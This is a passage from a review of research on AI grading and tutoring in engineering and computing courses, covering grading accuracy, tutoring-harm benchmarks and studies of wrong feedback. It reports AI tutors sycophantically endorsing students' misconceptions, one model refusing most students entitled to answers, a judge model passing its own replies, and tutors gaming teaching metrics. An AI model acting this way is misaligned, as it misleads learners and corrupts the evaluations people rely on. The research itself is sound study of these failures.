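The comparison may overstate the accuracy of the Gemini models. The experts corrected drafts by Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of transcribing the pages from scratch, so any misreading they overlooked would count as correct. The error counts also come from comparisons made by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sun and colleagues checked this step by hand on 186 transcriptions from three other models and found that it caught about 91% of the reading errors.

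The share of reading errors that affected the grade ranged from 8% for Gemini 3 Pro to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misread symbols affected grades about a fifth of the time, while misread diagrams often did so less than a tenth of the time. The rubrics mostly check equations, so the lower figure for diagrams does not mean that diagrams are unimportant. A tutor that comments on every step would expose more of these errors than a grader that deducts points.

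Rechecking the solutions that had lost points raised agreement on the exact deductions from 66.9% to 75.8% on solutions from 18 other students, with GPT-5.1 as the reader. A teaching assistant had to look at only 4.4% of the pages. But if a misreading hides a student's mistake, the solution gets full marks and is not rechecked.

### Handwritten exams and sketches in 2026

More recent models can grade directly from a scan. Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, using a short electronics quiz that students at the University of Ljubljana answered in Slovenian. For one question, students had to sketch two batteries connected in parallel to a load and derive the voltage across the load. The lecturer supplied a handwritten model answer and a few rules, such as judging a circuit by its connections and not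 by how it is drawn.

The system first checks that an answer exists, because during development a model occasionally invented one for a blank space. It then grades each answer three times and merges the results. On average, the final marks differed from the lecturer's by 7.8 points out of 100 with GPT-5.2 and by 7.9 with Gemini 3 Pro, and neither model's marks were noticeably too high or too low overall. GPT-4o's marks were much further off in the same system and on the same quiz, which is direct evidence that newer models grade more accurately.

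Even the best models marked less accurately without a reference solution. GPT-5.2's marks were then 6.4 points too high on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's were 8 points too high. Inflated marks usually mean that the model missed faults, so students who show a chatbot their homework without a reference solution will probably get too little criticism.

An average gap of eight points is tolerable in a weekly quiz but could change a student's grade in a final exam. Perš and colleagues suggest sending a paper to the lecturer when the three gradings differ by 40 points or more, a gap that occurred for about one student in six. This threshold is loose, since gradings as far apart as 45 and 84 would not trigger a review. The evaluation also used only one quiz and one lecturer's marks.

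The newest classroom study is AlGhamdi's *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), from a computer graphics course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. AlGhamdi had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grade 60 handwritten midterm exams that mixed Arabic and English. Running Claude Opus 4.6, it took about 45 minutes. On the 20 exams selected for comparison, its totals differed from AlGhamdi's by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20 and were on average 0.68 marks higher. When it graded 15 other exams twice, a week apart, no total changed by more than two marks.

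The two graders gave exactly the same mark on 99% of multiple-choice answers, 65% of short written answers and 55% of drawings. AlGhamdi concludes that agreement was weakest on drawings. Comparing exact matches is a little unfair to drawings, because the drawing question was worth three marks and each short answer only one, so the graders had more ways to disagree on the drawing. As a share of the available marks, the average gap between the graders was about 11% for drawings and 16% for short answers.

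Agreement was lowest on two questions about refresh rates and frame rates, which asked students to explain what was wrong with a friend's misleading advice. Claude tended to give credit for correct definitions of hertz and frames per second even when the answer didn't address the advice, which left students no reason to go back to the part they missed.

AlGhamdi also checked the written comments and found that 92.8% were accurate on answers that had lost marks, compared with 97.8% on answers with full marks. As in the older studies, feedback was less reliable for students who made mistakes.

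These results are probably somewhat too favourable. AlGhamdi compared the two sets of grades, then changed 11 of the human grades and seven of the AI's before calculating the agreement. Most disagreements stayed in, since 116 of the 440 individual grades had differed by at least half a mark. But the seven changed AI grades were some of the AI's clearest mistakes, such as misreading a crossed-out choice and giving credit for keywords when the answer showed no understanding. AlGhamdi was also the only human grader and the only person who judged the comments.

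AI graders can misjudge sketched graphs. In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) used a computer to generate thousands of imperfect graphs for physics exercises and had GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Astra grade them. In one exercise, a car drives forward, stops for a few seconds and then reverses, and the student must draw its velocity over time. The line must stay at zero during the stop, because a line that only crosses zero describes a car that reverses without pausing. In some gradings, the models correctly made this distinction, but one badly distorted graph got full marks even though its line was broken and branched and it had no clear zero level.

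Zammel and colleagues examined selected cases, so their study gives no error rate. They also found a problem with the rubric, which required, for example, a velocity above 0.1. Many graphs had no numbers on their axes, and the instructions did not explain how to apply the limit to them. The model still awarded exact amounts of partial credit, but the basis for these was unclear. They advise instructors to review full-mark answers as well, which the rechecking of circuit homework leaves out.

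These newer studies all involve grading finished work rather than tutoring conversations, and none covers fluid mechanics, so they can't show whether current tutors have overcome the worst problems in the Wollongong simulation. The EDU-CIRCUIT-HW results include no models released after late 2025, and the studies covered here have so far tested GPT-6 Astra only on synthetic graphs, not on students' handwriting.

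### Letting a rule checker find the faults

Another approach finds faults without using the language model. In *Sketch2Feedback* (Bansal, 2026), conventional image-processing software finds the arrows, wires and components in a drawing and maps how they connect. A rule checker compares this map with the exercise's requirements, such as a ground connection in a circuit. The language model then puts the list of broken rules into words. If the checker finds no broken rules, the system tells the student that the diagram looks correct.

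Bansal compared this rule-based system with a model that wrote feedback directly from the drawing. The test used 40 computer-generated circuits and 40 free-body diagrams, which show the forces on an object. On circuits, the rule-based system found 24% of the real faults and the direct model found 2%. On free-body diagrams, the rule-based system found 20% and the direct model found 40%. Neither system detected any missing components or batteries drawn the wrong way round.

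The rule checker did not prevent invented faults either, and only about half of the faults the system reported in circuits were real. (Bansal also gives a "hallucination rate" of 0.925, which is hard to reconcile with that figure if both describe shares of the reported faults.) The image-processing software had misread the drawings, and the checker applied its rules to the misreadings. The language model then turned the results into clear, specific advice without adding anything false. The feedback on circuits scored 5 out of 5 for being easy to act on because an automatic scoring method rewarded specific instructions whether or not the fault existed.

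Both language models were small and old by 2026 standards, and the drawings were synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of what a current system could do. As a next step, Bansal proposes replacing the image-processing software with a detector trained on diagram components. The rule checker might be far more useful with a diagram reader as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but Bansal did not test one.

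## Tests of how AI tutors behave in conversation

Even an accurate reply can cause pedagogical harm if it leaves the student nothing to work out. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks whether x is 2. A good tutor asks the student to put 2 into the equation and see what happens, while a harmful one replies that x is 5 and writes out the whole solution.

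Skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at teaching. Adak and colleagues note that the two skills did not improve together when *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on school mathematics. Developers train general-purpose models to be helpful, which usually means answering the question, but a good tutor often withholds the answer.

To test how AI models teach, researchers write or generate a student's messages, send the same messages to several models and collect the replies. A judge, usually another language model, then checks each reply against a list of faults. The score is either the share of replies in which the judge found a fault or the share in which it found none.

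### Four kinds of pedagogical harm

Suppose students have to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and one of them writes this:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

For −5, −2 and −9 the function returns 0, because `best` starts at 0 and none of these numbers is greater. A good tutor might ask what `best` holds before the loop starts, and whether any of the three numbers is greater than that. These questions are scaffolding, because they narrow the search but leave the student to find the bug.

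A tutor that gives away the answer tells the student to write `best = numbers[0]`. The tests then pass, but the student may well start from 0 again when later asked for the smallest number in a list.

Confirming a misconception does more lasting damage. The student might believe that Python can't compare negative numbers and suggest removing the minus signs first. If the tutor praises this idea and the student tries it, the function returns 9, which isn't in the list, and the student still believes something false about Python.

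A tutor can fail to scaffold by giving too little help as well as too much. Telling a stuck student to "look at your code again" doesn't reveal the solution, but it doesn't help the student make progress either. A tutor can also ignore the student's own approach. If a student finds the largest number in a list by sorting it and taking the last item, a tutor that insists on a loop makes the student abandon an idea that works. *MUSE* (2026) tested open models from four families on programming problems with several valid solutions. The models frequently steered students from a valid approach to the one the model preferred, which was sometimes worse.

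Accurate help can still be useless if it is too advanced or too basic for the student. Examples are using Laplace transforms to show a first-year engineering student why a capacitor blocks a steady current, and telling a final-year student what a capacitor is.

### SafeTutors

SafeTutors divides these harms much more finely, into 11 dimensions with 48 sub-risks:

| Dimension | Sub-risks | Example of what a tutor does |
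|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 4 | supplies the full solution |
| Epistemic | 5 | applies a rule where it doesn't hold |
| Metacognitive | 4 | says at once whether an answer is right, so the student never checks it |
| Motivational–affective | 5 | stresses the right answer over understanding |
| Developmental and equity | 5 | uses terms above the student's level |
| Instructional alignment | 5 | uses definitions that conflict with the course's |
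| Behavioural and inquiry | 4 | does the student's graded assignment |
| Ethical–epistemic integrity | 4 | writes text that the student could hand in as their own |
| Informational–semantic | 4 | invents facts or explains a mechanism wrongly |
| Reflective–critical | 5 | presents one method without inviting comparison |
| Pedagogical relationship | 3 | takes over decisions about what to do next |

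The benchmark covers mathematics, physics and chemistry. It has no engineering or programming problems, and its mathematics questions were adapted from school word problems, so its rates may not hold for university technical courses.

Hazra and colleagues took about 500 existing questions in each subject and used a language model to turn them into messages from a student, each targeting one of the 11 dimensions. In a chemistry example, the student asks for the steps in making PVC without any explanation, which could lead the tutor to give only a recipe. GPT-5.2 then filtered the messages, and people with subject or teaching experience checked samples of them. This produced 3,135 single messages and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns, in which the student starts with a reasonable question and becomes more and more insistent.

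Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model) judged by majority vote whether each tutor showed the targeted harm. Two doctoral students with teaching experience also rated 900 single replies and 300 conversations. Hazra and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76, but it is unclear whether this measures the students' agreement with each other or with the model judges.

The test covered ten open models and GPT-5-mini. The open models had harm rates above 60% on most dimensions, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. In 33 comparisons on single messages, the largest Qwen2.5 model did better than the smallest in 17 and worse in 14.

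GPT-5-mini was the clearest example of how a tutor can be accurate but still teach poorly. Its harm rate on the informational dimension, which covers false facts and explanations, was at most 12% for single messages and 6% for conversations. On the metacognitive dimension, which includes whether the tutor makes students check their own work, the rate was 66% to 73% for single messages and above 90% for conversations.

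The abstract reports that "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in conversations. These figures are averages across models and subjects, and they cover only the pedagogical relationship, one of the 11 dimensions. Its three sub-risks are excessive trust in the AI, dependence on it and emotional attachment to it. So the 77.8% means that, when the student's messages were designed to provoke one of these problems, the judges found it in roughly three conversations out of four. It is not the share of all tutoring conversations that go badly, or of students who come to harm. (The paper's model-by-model rates average about 19% and 78%, close to the published figures.)

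The average rise across all 11 dimensions was much smaller, at 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. Informational harm fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

Part of the rise comes from the way the judges counted. A conversation fails if the harm appears at any point, so the risk adds up over several replies, as it did with the errors in the statistics exam. If every reply had an independent 17.7% chance of failing, about 62% of conversations with five replies would fail, and 79% of those with eight. On this assumption, most of the increase could occur even if the tutor got no worse during the conversation. The assumption is too simple, though, because it would put cognitive harm in physics at nearly 100% in conversations, when the rate actually rose from 74% to 86%. The judges also had different instructions for the two formats, and the student became pushier only in the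 longer one. For these reasons, the comparison is poor evidence that tutors get worse as a conversation goes on, though it is good evidence that tests of single replies miss problems.

The definitions are also strict. A reply counts as harmful if it provides information without making the student recall anything, or if it presents a single method without inviting alternatives, so a clear answer to a sensible question often counts as harmful. Fewer replies gave away the answer outright. The largest Qwen2.5 model did so in 38% of its single replies in chemistry, and two other large models did so in about 15%.

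Hazra and colleagues also scored whether the student seemed to learn during the conversation, and found improvement in 6% to 13% of cases. This result is weak evidence about learning, because the student's messages appear to have been written in advance to become more demanding whatever the tutor did.

### SHAPE: when a direct answer is good teaching

Withholding the answer can also be bad teaching. A student who has mastered determinants may only want to check a calculation, and guiding questions would waste their time. In *SHAPE*, a benchmark by Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), the right response therefore depends on what the student already knows.

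The subject is linear algebra, which many engineering and computing students take. Zhao and colleagues drew a graph of 211 concepts, with arrows from each concept to the ones that build on it. They represented each simulated student as a list of mastered concepts. When they removed a concept from a list, they also removed everything that depends on it. They combined these lists with 1,786 problems to get 9,087 student–question pairs.

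The rule for choosing between solving and teaching is:

solve if Req(q) ⊆ s, otherwise teach

Here s is the set of concepts the student has mastered, and Req(q) contains every concept that question q requires, including indirect prerequisites. The tutor may give the answer only if the student has mastered every concept in Req(q).

A student might ask for the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). In a simplified prerequisite graph, determinants lead to characteristic polynomials, which lead to eigenvalues. If the student has mastered all three concepts, the tutor can give the answer, 1 and 3. Another student might know how to multiply matrices but not have learned determinants, and so lack the other two concepts as well. The tutor should then withhold the answer and ask about determinants, the only missing concept this student is ready to learn.

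Zhao and colleagues measured how often each model withheld the answer when it should have, and how often it offered a solution when the rule allowed one. They also tested what happened when students pressed the tutor for an answer. The table gives each model's worse result from two kinds of pressure:

| Model | Withheld when required | Withheld under pressure | Solved when allowed (no pressure) |
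|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 24% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 4% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 12% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would rank first on a benchmark that rewarded only withholding answers, but without pressure it refused most students who were entitled to one. A third score measures how many of the replies that correctly withheld the answer asked questions that addressed a missing concept. Without pressure, this share was 96% for GPT-5 and about 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

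Checking the graph in a separate step before the model writes its reply made most models more robust. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro withheld the answer 77% of the time with this step, up from 4% without it, and GPT-5 did so 86% of the time, up from 74%. The smallest Qwen3 model hardly improved, and Zhao and colleagues suspect it can't follow the instructions well enough.

SHAPE's students are much simpler than real ones. They have either mastered a concept or not, they hold no misconceptions, and the tutor knows exactly what they know. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the first two simplifications and argue that they isolate the conflict between pressure and good teaching. A real tutor would have to estimate the student's knowledge from the conversation. Adak and colleagues found that only 20 of the 88 studies they examined did so, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose the tutor's next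 action.

### Agreeing with a student who is wrong

Students can also push a tutor to accept a mistake. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the user when the user is wrong. The benchmark covers computer science as well as mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and economics.

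Each test dialogue has four messages. The student states a misconception, the tutor responds, the student pushes back in one of three ways, and the tutor responds again. Only the tutor's last reply counts. In an invented programming example, a student believes that `b = a` copies a list in Python, when both names refer to the same list. The student might push back by citing something that is true elsewhere (assigning a struct in C does copy it), appealing to their lecture notes, or asking the tutor not to say that they are wrong.

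Kasneci and Kasneci combined 360 misconceptions with the three kinds of pressure and three levels of student confidence, and held back 30% of the misconceptions for refining the test. On the rest, GPT-5.2 gave in 14.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 14.0%. The similar totals hide different weaknesses:

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from another context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
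| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be corrected | 18.1% | 8.9% |

In computer science, GPT-5.2 was misled by facts from another context in 1.6% of cases but gave in to 19.8% of the pleas. Students who sounded more confident did not consistently get more agreement.

The true sycophancy rates are probably higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude judged all the replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed every case in which the two disagreed. They also reviewed 98 replies that both judges had passed and found ten of them sycophantic. If the same share holds for the other passed replies, the overall rate is about 23%. GPT-5.2 was the more lenient judge and passed all of its own replies.

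The student pushes back in every dialogue, and nobody scored the tutor's first reply. Some of the failures may therefore come from tutors that had accepted the misconception before the student pushed back.

Kasneci and Kasneci accept that blunt correction can discourage students and that a tutor should often follow the lecturer's conventions. They don't count a reply as sycophantic for being warm, cautious or deferential. A reply fails only if it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that it ought to correct. They answer the objection that sycophancy is a matter of quality, not safety, by arguing that students trust a tutor and rarely verify what it tells them, so agreement can entrench a false belief. Their benchmark does not test whether agreement has this effect, but a separate experiment found that an agreeable chatbot can mislead novices.

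### The EduEVAL-DB rubric

*EduEVAL-DB* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list of risks, and its data can be used to check the judges. The rubric covers explanations that are factually wrong, too shallow, padded with irrelevant material, unsuited to the student's level or ideologically biased. The dataset applies this rubric to 854 short explanations of 139 school questions in science, language and social science, but includes no conversations or university material.

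Human teachers wrote some of the explanations. GPT-5 wrote most of the others in the role of different teachers, such as one who rambles, one who leaves things out and one who is confidently wrong. Each role was meant to produce a particular fault, and two expert teachers checked about 30% of the resulting labels.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then tried to detect the faults. Its error rate was 1.2% for factual mistakes, 5.4% for the wrong level, 21.6% for irrelevant material and 32.0% for shallowness. Each fault occurs in 139 of the 715 explanations tested, so a judge that never reported any fault would have an error rate of 19.4%, which is lower than Gemini's for irrelevant material and shallowness.

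The labels may partly explain this result, because Irigoyen and colleagues kept the model-written explanations under 400 characters, and Gemini may have been right to find some of the supposedly good ones shallow. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about harm rates that rely on model judges. A small Llama model did much better after training on the collection, with an error rate of 4.8% for shallowness, but it may have learned to recognise the roles instead of the faults.

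### From benchmark scores to real students

Simulated students let researchers send identical messages to every model, and no real student is misled by a bad reply. But language models are poor at playing struggling students. According to research summarised in *StudentSim* (2026), simulated students solve a different share of problems from real ones and make different kinds of errors. Teachers also found them too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) adds that hardly any studies have thoroughly checked how closely simulated students resemble real ones.

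Real students also follow an AI tutor's lead less than the students in benchmark chats do. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,490 chats from nine collections, using a model to score how far students followed the tutor's lead, from −1 (the student sets the agenda) to +1 (the student follows). The average score ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across four benchmark collections. It was 0.30 on a self-study platform for university science and engineering students, even though that tutor had instructions to guide them. It was about zero for two university chatbots without such instructions, one of which was used for programming coursework.

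Neagu and colleagues don't think low scores are necessarily bad. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and a guiding question may only frustrate them. SafeTutors and SHAPE include students who resist guidance, but neither accounts for how long the student has been trying.

Another limitation is that the percentages describe particular systems. SafeTutors mostly tested open models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have since replaced those tested in SHAPE and EduFrameTrap. Kasneci and Kasneci say their rates may change with the model version, the prompt and any training for teaching. A university would therefore have to rerun the tests on the tutor it plans to use.

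Nobody has yet shown that a better score on one of these benchmarks leads to better exam results. The closest evidence from a computing course is *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which classified 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini gave to 203 students in an introductory AI course with programming assignments. The model had no instructions about teaching. It solved the task outright in 55% of its replies, explained how to do it in another 40%, and gave hints in only 0.3%.

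SafeTutors would count many of these replies as harmful. However, the average amount of help that students received barely predicted their scores in three later exams without AI. Earlier grades and the kinds of questions students asked explained 12% to 30% of the variation in exam scores. Adding the level of help explained only another one or two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The level of help may still matter. Nearly all the students received a lot of it, so a course in which some students mostly got hints would be a much better test.

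The benchmark researchers largely accept this objection. Kasneci and Kasneci describe their results as a warning sign to check before deployment, and say that showing harm to learning would require controlled or long-term studies. Two of the SafeTutors researchers, Hazra and Banerjee, also worked on Adak and colleagues' review, which concludes that claims about learning require evidence from real learners.

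If the judge rewards questions, a tutor trained to score well can learn to end every reply with one, whether or not it helps. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports that optimising a tutor for a teaching metric can make its tutoring worse. It recommends testing pairs of cases that differ in one fact about the student, and scoring whether the tutor's decision changes. Under this scoring, a tutor would gain nothing by asking every student the same question.

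*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured both teaching behaviour and test results for the same AI tutors, though outside technical courses. People preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, spent an hour with one of 13 tutors and then took a test without help. The researchers also checked the transcripts for six teaching behaviours, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Anthropic's models showed these behaviours more often than most, but among the strongest students in the mathematics section, four of the five largest average gains came with Google's Gemini models. Although this comparison was exploratory and covered only a quarter of the students in that section, it is a reason not to choose a tutor on its behaviour score alone.

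## What wrong or over-agreeable feedback does to students

To measure how wrong feedback harms students, researchers have to let students receive it and then test them on the same material. Counting the errors isn't enough, because a student may notice an error, skip the comment or work out the right answer anyway. The most detailed evidence comes from an introductory computing course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which had about 600 students with no programming experience.

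### An autograder with known error rates

The course asked students to read short pieces of Python and explain in plain English what they do. An invented example:

```
def f(x):
    total = 0
    for n in x:
        if n > 0:
            total = total + n
    return total
```

A good answer is that the function adds up the positive numbers in `x`. The autograder marked each answer right or wrong. It had learned from hand-graded answers which words and pairs of words were typical of right and wrong answers, and it contained no language model. "Counts the positive numbers in x" is wrong but shares most of its words with a right answer, so it might pass. The grader could also reject a right answer such as "returns whether x is odd or even", because "odd" and "even" usually conflict.

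Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, studied the system in spring 2020, when its marks counted towards students' grades. It accepted 15% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. If students submit 100 answers and 60 are right, those rates give:

| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 34 | 40 |
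| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 60 answers marked right, 6 are wrong, and of the 40 marked wrong, 6 are right. The mix of errors changes with the student's ability. If a struggling student got only 20 of 100 answers right, the autograder would accept 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If a strong student got 90 right, it would reject 9 right answers and about 8 wrong ones, so roughly half of the rejected answers would be right.

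The instructor had set the autograder to accept more wrong answers so that it would reject fewer right ones, because unfair rejections seemed more harmful to the course. Hsu and colleagues found that students who expected more unfair rejections were less satisfied and thought the grading less fair. Many students had never considered that the autograder might accept a wrong answer, although they thought this was also unfair and bad for learning.

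In a later study of the same course, students' estimates of the autograder's error rates were also far off. On average, they thought it rejected about a third of right answers and accepted about 11% of wrong ones.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

That later study, *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), compared the harm from the two kinds of mistake. By then the autograder was about 87% accurate, roughly as good as the course's teaching assistants. The analysis covers 36 students who completed an online survey and 29 who worked through similar problems in an interview.

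Everyone answered a set of practice problems. After each one, they saw their mark and some model answers, whether or not they had passed. They then took a test, without feedback, on slightly changed versions of the same problems. In the example above, `>` would become `<`, so the function would add up the negative numbers.

Researchers can't assign a student to write a wrong answer, so this was not a fully randomised experiment. Instead, the software marked two practice problems right and two wrong whatever the student wrote, which produced many more mistakes than usual. Li, Hsu and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare wrongly marked answers with correctly marked ones, adjusting for the student, the problem and the student's confidence. The model gives these chances of a right answer on the later test:

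| Practice answer | Interview | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and marked wrong | 40% | 37% |
| Wrong, but marked right | 29% | 16% |
| Right, and marked right | 67% | 67% |
| Right, but marked wrong | 62% | 36% |

Accepting a wrong answer lowered the chance of a right answer later by about 11 percentage points in the interviews and 21 in the survey. The published effects are odds ratios. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The ratio was 0.58 in the interviews and 0.36 in the survey, or about 0.2 SD and between 0.2 and 0.5 SD, respectively, on the researchers' conversion scale.

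Part of the explanation is that students spend less time on feedback when they are told they have passed. Survey participants spent an average of 4.8 seconds on the feedback when the autograder correctly marked them wrong, and 1.4 seconds less when it mistakenly passed them. One interviewee said they usually skipped the model answers, but would never have realised they were wrong without reading them.

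Passing also made students less likely to recognise their mistake when they did read the feedback. In the survey, students recognised a wrong answer as wrong 75% of the time when the autograder rejected it and 20% when it accepted it. In the interviews, the figures were 73% and 37%. The difference remained when the researchers compared students who had spent the same time on the feedback. Interviewees often said that their answer was "similar" to the model answers. A student who has written "counts the positive numbers" and passed may read "returns the sum of the positive numbers" and notice only the words that match.

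Students who spotted their mistake were more likely to get the changed problem right later. In the interviews, their odds of a right answer were about 2.7 times those of students who missed it, and in the survey they were 3.5 times as high. Students gave 91 wrong test answers after their incorrect work was marked correct, and 55 of those answers repeated the original mistake or added new ones.

In the survey, wrong rejections lowered the later score by 31 points and wrong acceptances by 21, although the estimate for wrong rejections rests on only 19 answers. The reason to consider wrong acceptances worse is that they did harm in both settings and left misunderstandings in place. Of the 23 wrong answers that followed a wrong rejection, 22 showed that the student understood the code. Usually, the student thought their phrasing had lost them the mark and rewrote it in a way that was too vague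 to pass.

Li, Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend accepting fewer wrong answers in practice work, even though the autograder would then reject more right ones. The instructor had done the opposite. If a stricter setting accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones, the 100 answers above would include 2 undeserved passes and 12 unfair rejections. That may be worthwhile on homework, where an unfair rejection does little harm, but it would be hard to defend in an exam.

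Both groups took the test in the same session as the practice, so the study doesn't show how long the damage lasts. A language model's feedback is also longer than a simple mark and can be wrong in more ways. But students have the same reason to stop reading after a pass from either kind of software.

### Stronger students and interviewees

Mistaken passes hurt students who expected an A more than those who expected a B or C, though only in the survey. The chance of later giving a right answer fell from 45% to 19% for students expecting an A, and from 24% to 11% for the others. Students expecting an A also noticed fewer of the mistaken passes, 18% compared with 28%.

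The researchers suggest that stronger students are more confident in their answers, including the wrong ones, and so more willing to believe a favourable mark, but they did not test this directly. The stronger students' drop was also larger partly because they started with a higher chance of answering correctly. In both groups, that chance fell by a little over half.

Noticing a mistake was not always enough for weaker students. One interviewee, who got every problem wrong, compared reading the feedback to sitting through a lecture and wanted to talk it through with a tutor. This student usually agreed with the autograder because they had no basis for disagreeing.

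Marking correct answers wrong did no clear harm in the interviews, unlike in the survey. Neither the time students spent on the feedback nor whether they noticed the mistake explained the difference. Li, Hsu and colleagues think the interviews themselves protected students, because interviewees had to explain why they thought their answers were right or wrong. This is plausible, since explaining good reasoning aloud makes it harder to abandon over one bad mark. However, the researchers did not randomly assign students to the interview or the survey, and students who volunteer for an 80-minute interview may be more thorough anyway.

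Model answers can show students that a tutor accepted a wrong answer, but this doesn't necessarily make them more suspicious. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) had 27 computing students practise the same kind of problem in text chats with a "human" tutor and an "AI" tutor. One person secretly played both and made some genuine mistakes. In one chat, the supposed AI accepted a student's answer that the code removed everything except strings, when it actually removed the strings. The student noticed only on seeing the model answers, and dismissed the mistake as the kind of thing an AI forgets. Students thought less of a tutor after noticing a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away, whether they thought the tutor was a human or an AI.

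### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

An AI tutor can also make false statements about the subject itself, like the silent errors that Herklotz and colleagues found in GPT-4's exam feedback. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how learners cope with such errors by programming an introductory statistics chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topics being studied.

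The 177 participants, all college students or adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot questions at any time. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and correct reports earned a small bonus. Participants still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), published by lead researcher Tiffany Li's university.

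Learners who encountered errors planted in the chatbot's answers got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot had none got 60% to 66% of the same problems right. Learners chose when to ask for help, so those who were struggling may have asked more often and seen more errors. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the gap was at least 30 points.

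Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it. In the Illinois survey, 17 of 36 students admitted not reporting every mistake they saw. Even so, the low scores suggest that most of the false information went unnoticed. At the statistics exam's error rate, a term of exercises could contain roughly 24 errors. If students caught only 15% of them, they would miss about 20.

Participants could use the chatbot during the practice problems, so the scores measure assisted performance. They show that learners used false information, but they don't show whether learners still believed it a month later. Li, Song and colleagues still conclude that undetected errors harmed learning and learners' confidence in their own ability.

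The errors affected some groups more than others. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report them. Women and people who knew less about statistics had larger drops in their practice scores. Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help a beginner who has nothing to compare it with. Others assumed that such a fluent chatbot must know better. Participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more errors.

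Errors hurt the less knowledgeable learners here, whereas in Illinois the stronger students missed more of the mistaken passes. Knowledge probably helps learners notice a false statement about statistics because it conflicts with what they know. A mistaken pass agrees with what the student has just written, so a confident student is probably less likely to question it.

Li suggests introducing such chatbots only after students have learned the basics, such as when revising for a test. The team has since tried shorter and less confident replies, with mixed results (Li, Song and colleagues, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, 2026).

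### When students learned from wrong feedback

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in mathematics, outside a technical course, found almost the opposite. It assigned 252 learners on an online tutoring platform to four groups. One group received accurate feedback from a language model on 12 problems. In a second group half of the feedback contained errors, in a third all of it did, and the fourth received no feedback. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

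Learners answered the same questions before and after the lesson. Those whose feedback always contained errors improved significantly, as did those with accurate feedback, and both groups improved more than learners with no feedback. The group whose feedback always contained errors was also more confused and spent more time on the task than the group with no feedback.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong and thought harder about the problems as a result. Learners did rate the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback. But the trial did not test whether the extra thought caused the improvement. (The published summary contradicts itself on whether learners found the faulty feedback more or less useful, so that result is best ignored.)

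The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because flawed help can be worse than accurate help but still better than none. The statistics study compared a faulty chatbot with one without planted errors, while the main finding of the mathematics trial comes from comparing faulty feedback with no feedback.

The errors may also have differed in kind. Feedback on the equation 4x − 6 = 14 might correctly tell a student to add 6 to both sides and divide by 4, but then give the answer as 4 instead of 5. The student has still seen the right method. A chatbot might instead say that a p-value is the probability that chance alone produced the result, which is a common misconception. A student who believes this will get questions about interpreting p-values wrong. Li, Song and colleagues designed their errors to concern the topic being practised, so those errors probably did more harm than an arithmetic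 slip would.

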